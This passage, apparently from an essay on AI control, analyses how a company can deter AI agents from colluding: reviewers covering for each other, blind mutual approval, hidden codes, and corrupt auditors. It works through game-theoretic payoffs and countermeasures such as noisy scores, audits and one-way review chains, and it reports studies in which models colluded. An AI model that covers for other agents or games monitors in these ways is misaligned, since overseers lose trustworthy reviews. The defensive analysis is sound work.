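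Noise has a drawback if the company also uses the noisy score to reward its agents. In the model in Ray's *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents* (2025), a principal pays each agent a fixed amount plus a share of the team's measured output. Measurement gets noisier as the team grows, and the agents dislike variable pay, perhaps because a run of low payments could exhaust their computing budget. Ray finds that the principal should respond to more noise mainly by shrinking the team rather than by weakening rewards. If the variance of the noise grows with the square of team size, making measurement four times as noisy halves both the best team size and the profit, while each agent's share of the output stays the same.

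The principal can also pay a supervisor to measure output more precisely. In the same example, halving the supervisor's costs doubles the best team size. But the agents in Ray's model work together only once, and each one's best effort doesn't depend on what the others do, so no scheme can arise in the model. Shrinking the team to improve measurement could make a scheme easier to sustain, because a small group can discipline its members using a pooled score that would be useless to a large group.

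If the company tried to avoid Ray's cost by paying its agents according to the true score while showing them only the flipped one, their pay would reveal the true score. Paying each reviewer for the accuracy of its own reviews, as measured by audits, would be safer because that pay would reveal nothing about the reviewer's partner.

### What silence costs

Agents that can't share enough information make worse decisions. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives the example of one agent that knows which type of connector a customer ordered and another that knows which type the company delivered. If there are two equally likely types, each agent can only estimate a 50% chance of a match. They learn nothing new by exchanging these estimates, but they can find out whether the connectors match by exchanging the types.

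Chu and Shen tested this with language models that had to decide whether products met an order's requirements. Combining the agents' probability estimates gave 44 correct answers out of 60, while passing on the underlying facts gave all 60. In another task, one agent held a table and another knew which entry was needed. With a tight limit on message length, the agents got 74 of 100 cases right when the table's owner had to write first, and all 100 when the other agent could ask for the entry. Writing the table more compactly removed this difference in the cases tested, so better message formats can sometimes replace conversation.

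*Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) considers having agents exchange only the actions they propose to take, which needs very little communication. The advantage for a company worried about schemes is that agents learn what their partners intend to do but not what they did earlier. But agents would have to judge how certain their partners are, and the paper suggests that reliable collaboration may depend on that judgment.

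How much agents need to talk depends heavily on the task. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared 260 combinations of models, tasks and team structures, using the same tools and computing budgets. By their estimate, teams of isolated agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 7.8 for agents that talked directly to one another and 4.4 for agents that communicated through a central coordinator. These factors did not significantly predict performance once Kim and colleagues controlled for other features of the teams, so they are weak evidence that isolation itself causes failures.

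On a software engineering benchmark, isolated agents did 14.9% worse than a single agent, agents that talked directly did 5.4% worse, and those with a coordinator did 3.1% worse. On financial analysis, agents with a coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent, and those that talked directly did 74.5% better. On command-line tasks, isolated agents did 1.7% better than a single agent, but those with a coordinator did 19.2% worse. Routing all messages through a coordinator, where the company can read them, may therefore do little harm to performance in some kinds of work, but the company has to make sure the coordinator doesn't join a scheme.

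### When watching one another helps the principal

Monitoring one another can also keep agents honest. Che and Yoo (2001), in *Optimal Incentives for Teams*, showed that a principal can use the incentives that agents give one another when they work together repeatedly. For example, if the principal rewards joint success, an agent may work harder because its partner would respond to shirking by shirking too.

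*Explicit and Implicit Incentives for Multiple Agents* (Glover, 2012) gives an example with two managers over two periods, where each period of effort costs a manager 1. Rewarding the managers jointly and letting them discipline each other costs the employer 15.59 per manager, while comparing their results and forgoing mutual discipline costs 18. If their results depend more on shared luck, the cost with mutual discipline rises to 20.82, while the cost of comparing results is still 18. Glover also points out that judging each agent only by its own results prevents collusion but gives up the free monitoring that mutual discipline provides.

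Hiding agents' work from one another therefore does the most harm where their tasks depend on each other. In *Formal vs. Informal Monitoring in Teams*, Gershkov and Winter (2014) find that peer monitoring can replace some of the principal's own monitoring when the agents' efforts complement each other. When one agent's effort can replace another's, the principal should monitor equally closely with or without peer monitoring. In *Optimal Team Composition*, Glover and Kim (2020) similarly find that team members with different specialties are better at giving one another useful incentives than interchangeable members are.

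According to Glover, interchangeable agents are also tempted to take turns doing the work. The company therefore has more reason to withhold information from them, and loses the least by doing so. Two reviewers that do the same job are probably closer to this case than a designer and a tester who rely on each other's work.

Sharing information can itself be a repeated game. *Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements* (2016) applies folk theorems to firms that agree to tell one another about security problems. The firms can sustain this sharing if there are noisy public assessments of what each one shared, or if the assessments are private and the firms tell one another what they saw. If a company's agents reported errors to one another only in return for similar favours, with the same payoffs as in the cover-up game, flipping a third of the scores would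 destroy this cooperation, just as it destroys a symmetric scheme.

Unlike a scheme, however, error reporting can have the company's open support, so the company should reward agents directly for reporting errors before it weakens the signals that make them do so for one another.

### Giving agents the faults but not the names

The company can also try to let agents see what their task requires while keeping the information about who complied to itself. For example, only the overseer sees the readings from the probes that Rose and colleagues use.

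Useful information often also reveals whether an agent complied with a covert agreement. Agent B needs a list of the faults in its program, but a list from A's review also shows that A refused to cover for B. The company could instead give B a single list that combines A's findings with those from automatic tests, without saying which are A's.

Suppose the tests find a share *s* of B's faulty work, and B gains nothing from a cover-up if the tests catch the fault anyway. Being covered for is then worth 1.5(1 − *s*) to B. If the list showed its sources, the scheme could remain worthwhile until the tests found two thirds of the faults. With a combined list, A's refusal to cover raises the chance that B sees a fault by only 1 − *s*. If each agent reacts only to its latest list, covering can return at most 1.5(1 − *s*)² in the next period, before discounting. This falls below the 0.5 that an agent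 gives up by covering once the tests find about 42% of the faults. Patient agents might sustain the scheme with more elaborate strategies, but the company has weakened it without hiding any faults from B.

Giving agents less choice over what to pass on also helps. In one of Chu and Shen's formats, a fixed rule selects the facts and a program copies them into a message, which would leave agents almost no room for a hidden code. This produced the perfect score on the product task, but the same approach failed in a quarter of the table cases. Nakamura and colleagues recommend checking agents' claims against shared records instead of trusting messages from other agents, and placing stricter controls on agents that assign resources.

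Changing who reviews whom can remove the chance to return a favour. *Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production* (Ichihashi, Li and Zou, 2026) arranges peer review as a one-way chain. The principal checks the agent whose work it understands best, uses that agent's findings to judge the next one, and so on. No agent's pay depends on someone further down the chain. If A reviews B but B doesn't review A, B can't return a favour by covering for A. However, the model doesn't include collusion, and A and B might trade other favours. The chain also costs more than mutual review because the principal ignores useful information from agents further down.

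Ichihashi and colleagues find that the principal can reduce the cost by assigning tasks at random and in secret. Most agents work where they can learn the most, but occasionally two work on closely related tasks and can earn large bonuses. Because no agent knows whether a colleague can check it, the principal can motivate all of them without always giving them closely related tasks. The secrecy would probably also make it harder for agents to know who they could trade favours with.

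Even a signal that only the company sees can harm useful cooperation if the company acts on false alarms. Mohsin and Rahman tested their detectors on honest agents that coordinated in private and on groups that openly favoured the colluders' option because of its cost. If agents learn from suspensions, suspending such groups after every alarm would teach them to avoid useful conversations.

### Agents that feel no temptation

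Noise works by making partners less able to punish a defection, so it achieves little if nobody wants to defect. Suppose A values B's payoff at κ times its own. Covering lowers A's payoff by 0.5 and raises B's by 1.5, so A wants to cover whenever κ is above one third, even if the two meet only once. Agents that fully share a goal have a κ of 1, which is well above that threshold.

Suppose training has made covering so attractive that an agent loses 0.5 by refusing, so *g* is −0.5. The combined condition then requires an *hF* of 0.875 with the unflipped team score and 0.5 with a score that carries no information. Noise lowers the penalty the company needs but can't replace it. If the agents don't care about penalties, as seemed true of METR's agents, paying them to report each other is also unlikely to help.

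The company can still inspect the work and repair it, even if agents don't respond to incentives. If the tests catch most of the faults, covering achieves little. The company can also change the training that made covering attractive.

Copies of one model may cover for each other just because they make the same choice in the same situation. Giving the copies different information or using different models could break this pattern. However, different models still colluded in one of Keppo and colleagues' pairings and in *Institutional AI*. Most of Nakamura and colleagues' experiments used teams that shared one model. Until there is better evidence, a company should not rely on a mixed team to police itself.

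### Coordination within a single period

Agents may also coordinate on bad work without the threat of later punishment. Suppose the company has both reviewers judge the same piece of work and pays each 2 if they agree. Checking costs a reviewer 0.5 and always reveals any fault, and 40% of the work is faulty. The table shows one reviewer's payoff.

| | Partner checks | Partner approves blindly |
|---|---|---|
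| Reviewer checks | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Reviewer approves blindly | 1.2 | 2 |

If two reviewers both check or both approve blindly, neither gains by switching alone, but both earn more when they approve blindly. Blind approval doesn't require them to communicate, meet again or observe each other, so neither noise nor a ban on messages would help.

Glover proposes auditing both agents and paying an agent the most when it worked and its partner did not. Suppose the company audits a tenth of the work and pays a bonus of 35 to a reviewer that was right when its partner was wrong. If the partner approves blindly, a reviewer that checks wins the bonus 4% of the time. This raises its payoff from 0.7 to 2.1, above the 2 it would get by approving blindly. Checking is now best whatever the partner does, and if both check, the company never pays the bonus.

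If the reviewers meet repeatedly, the bonus gives them a new way to collude. They could take turns being lazy so that the other wins the bonus, and average 1.65 instead of 1.5. The scheme that the bonus replaces enforced itself, but in this one the lazy reviewer could gain 0.3 by checking when it isn't supposed to. The reviewers would therefore have to monitor each other, which the company can make harder with noise and secrecy.

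*Monitoring Teams* (2021) finds that a principal that wants honest work to be the only possible outcome should always use all of its monitoring capacity and divide the agents into groups of equal size, each with its own performance signal. Signals about smaller groups come closer to identifying a defector, so the principal should not show these signals to the agents.

### When the company does not know the payoffs

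The conditions for breaking a scheme depend on *g* and *F*, which the company can only estimate. When it flips a fifth of the scores, the required *hF* is 0.29 if *g* is 0.5, 0.48 if *g* is 0.1 and 0.53 if *g* is zero, meaning the agents feel no temptation. Planning for a *g* of zero therefore protects the company as long as the true *g* isn't negative. If a penalty matters half as much to the agents as the company thinks, the company has to uncover the scheme twice as often.

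Past behaviour may be a poor guide to these payoffs. *Data-Driven Contract Design for Multi-Agent Systems with Collusion Detection* (2021) studies agents that can profit under a one-off contract by jointly supplying only as much effort as one of them would supply alone. They can sometimes gain more by imitating agents of a different type, which would mislead a principal trying to infer their type from their work. A repeated contract that checks for collusion can deter them.

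A more basic objection is that language models may not maximise any payoff. Rauba and colleagues reply that developers explicitly train models to optimise objectives, so payoff maximisation may describe them better than it describes people. But a model's training objective may differ from the payoffs a company later assigns it. For example, merely announcing monitoring had little effect in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*.

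Random audits remain useful because they measure how often agents cover for each other, whatever their motives. If the company audits 100 randomly chosen periods and finds no cover-ups, it can be 95% confident that they occur in less than about 3% of periods. If audits catch only half of cover-ups, the limit is about 6%. The company can randomly assign different flip rates and penalties to different pairs, then compare how often equally thorough audits find cover-ups. The comparison would also show whether hiding information is making a scheme more stable, as Sugaya and Wolitzky found it can for some cartels.

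If the auditors may be corrupt, these counts are unreliable, and the company would need to compare auditors at different pay levels, as Ortner and Chassang do. To try pay levels it doesn't yet use, it can change the pay of a few auditors and interpret their reports before the reviewers have adjusted their bribes. This works only for small changes in the overall policy, so the company would have to improve its audits step by step and let behaviour settle before each comparison.
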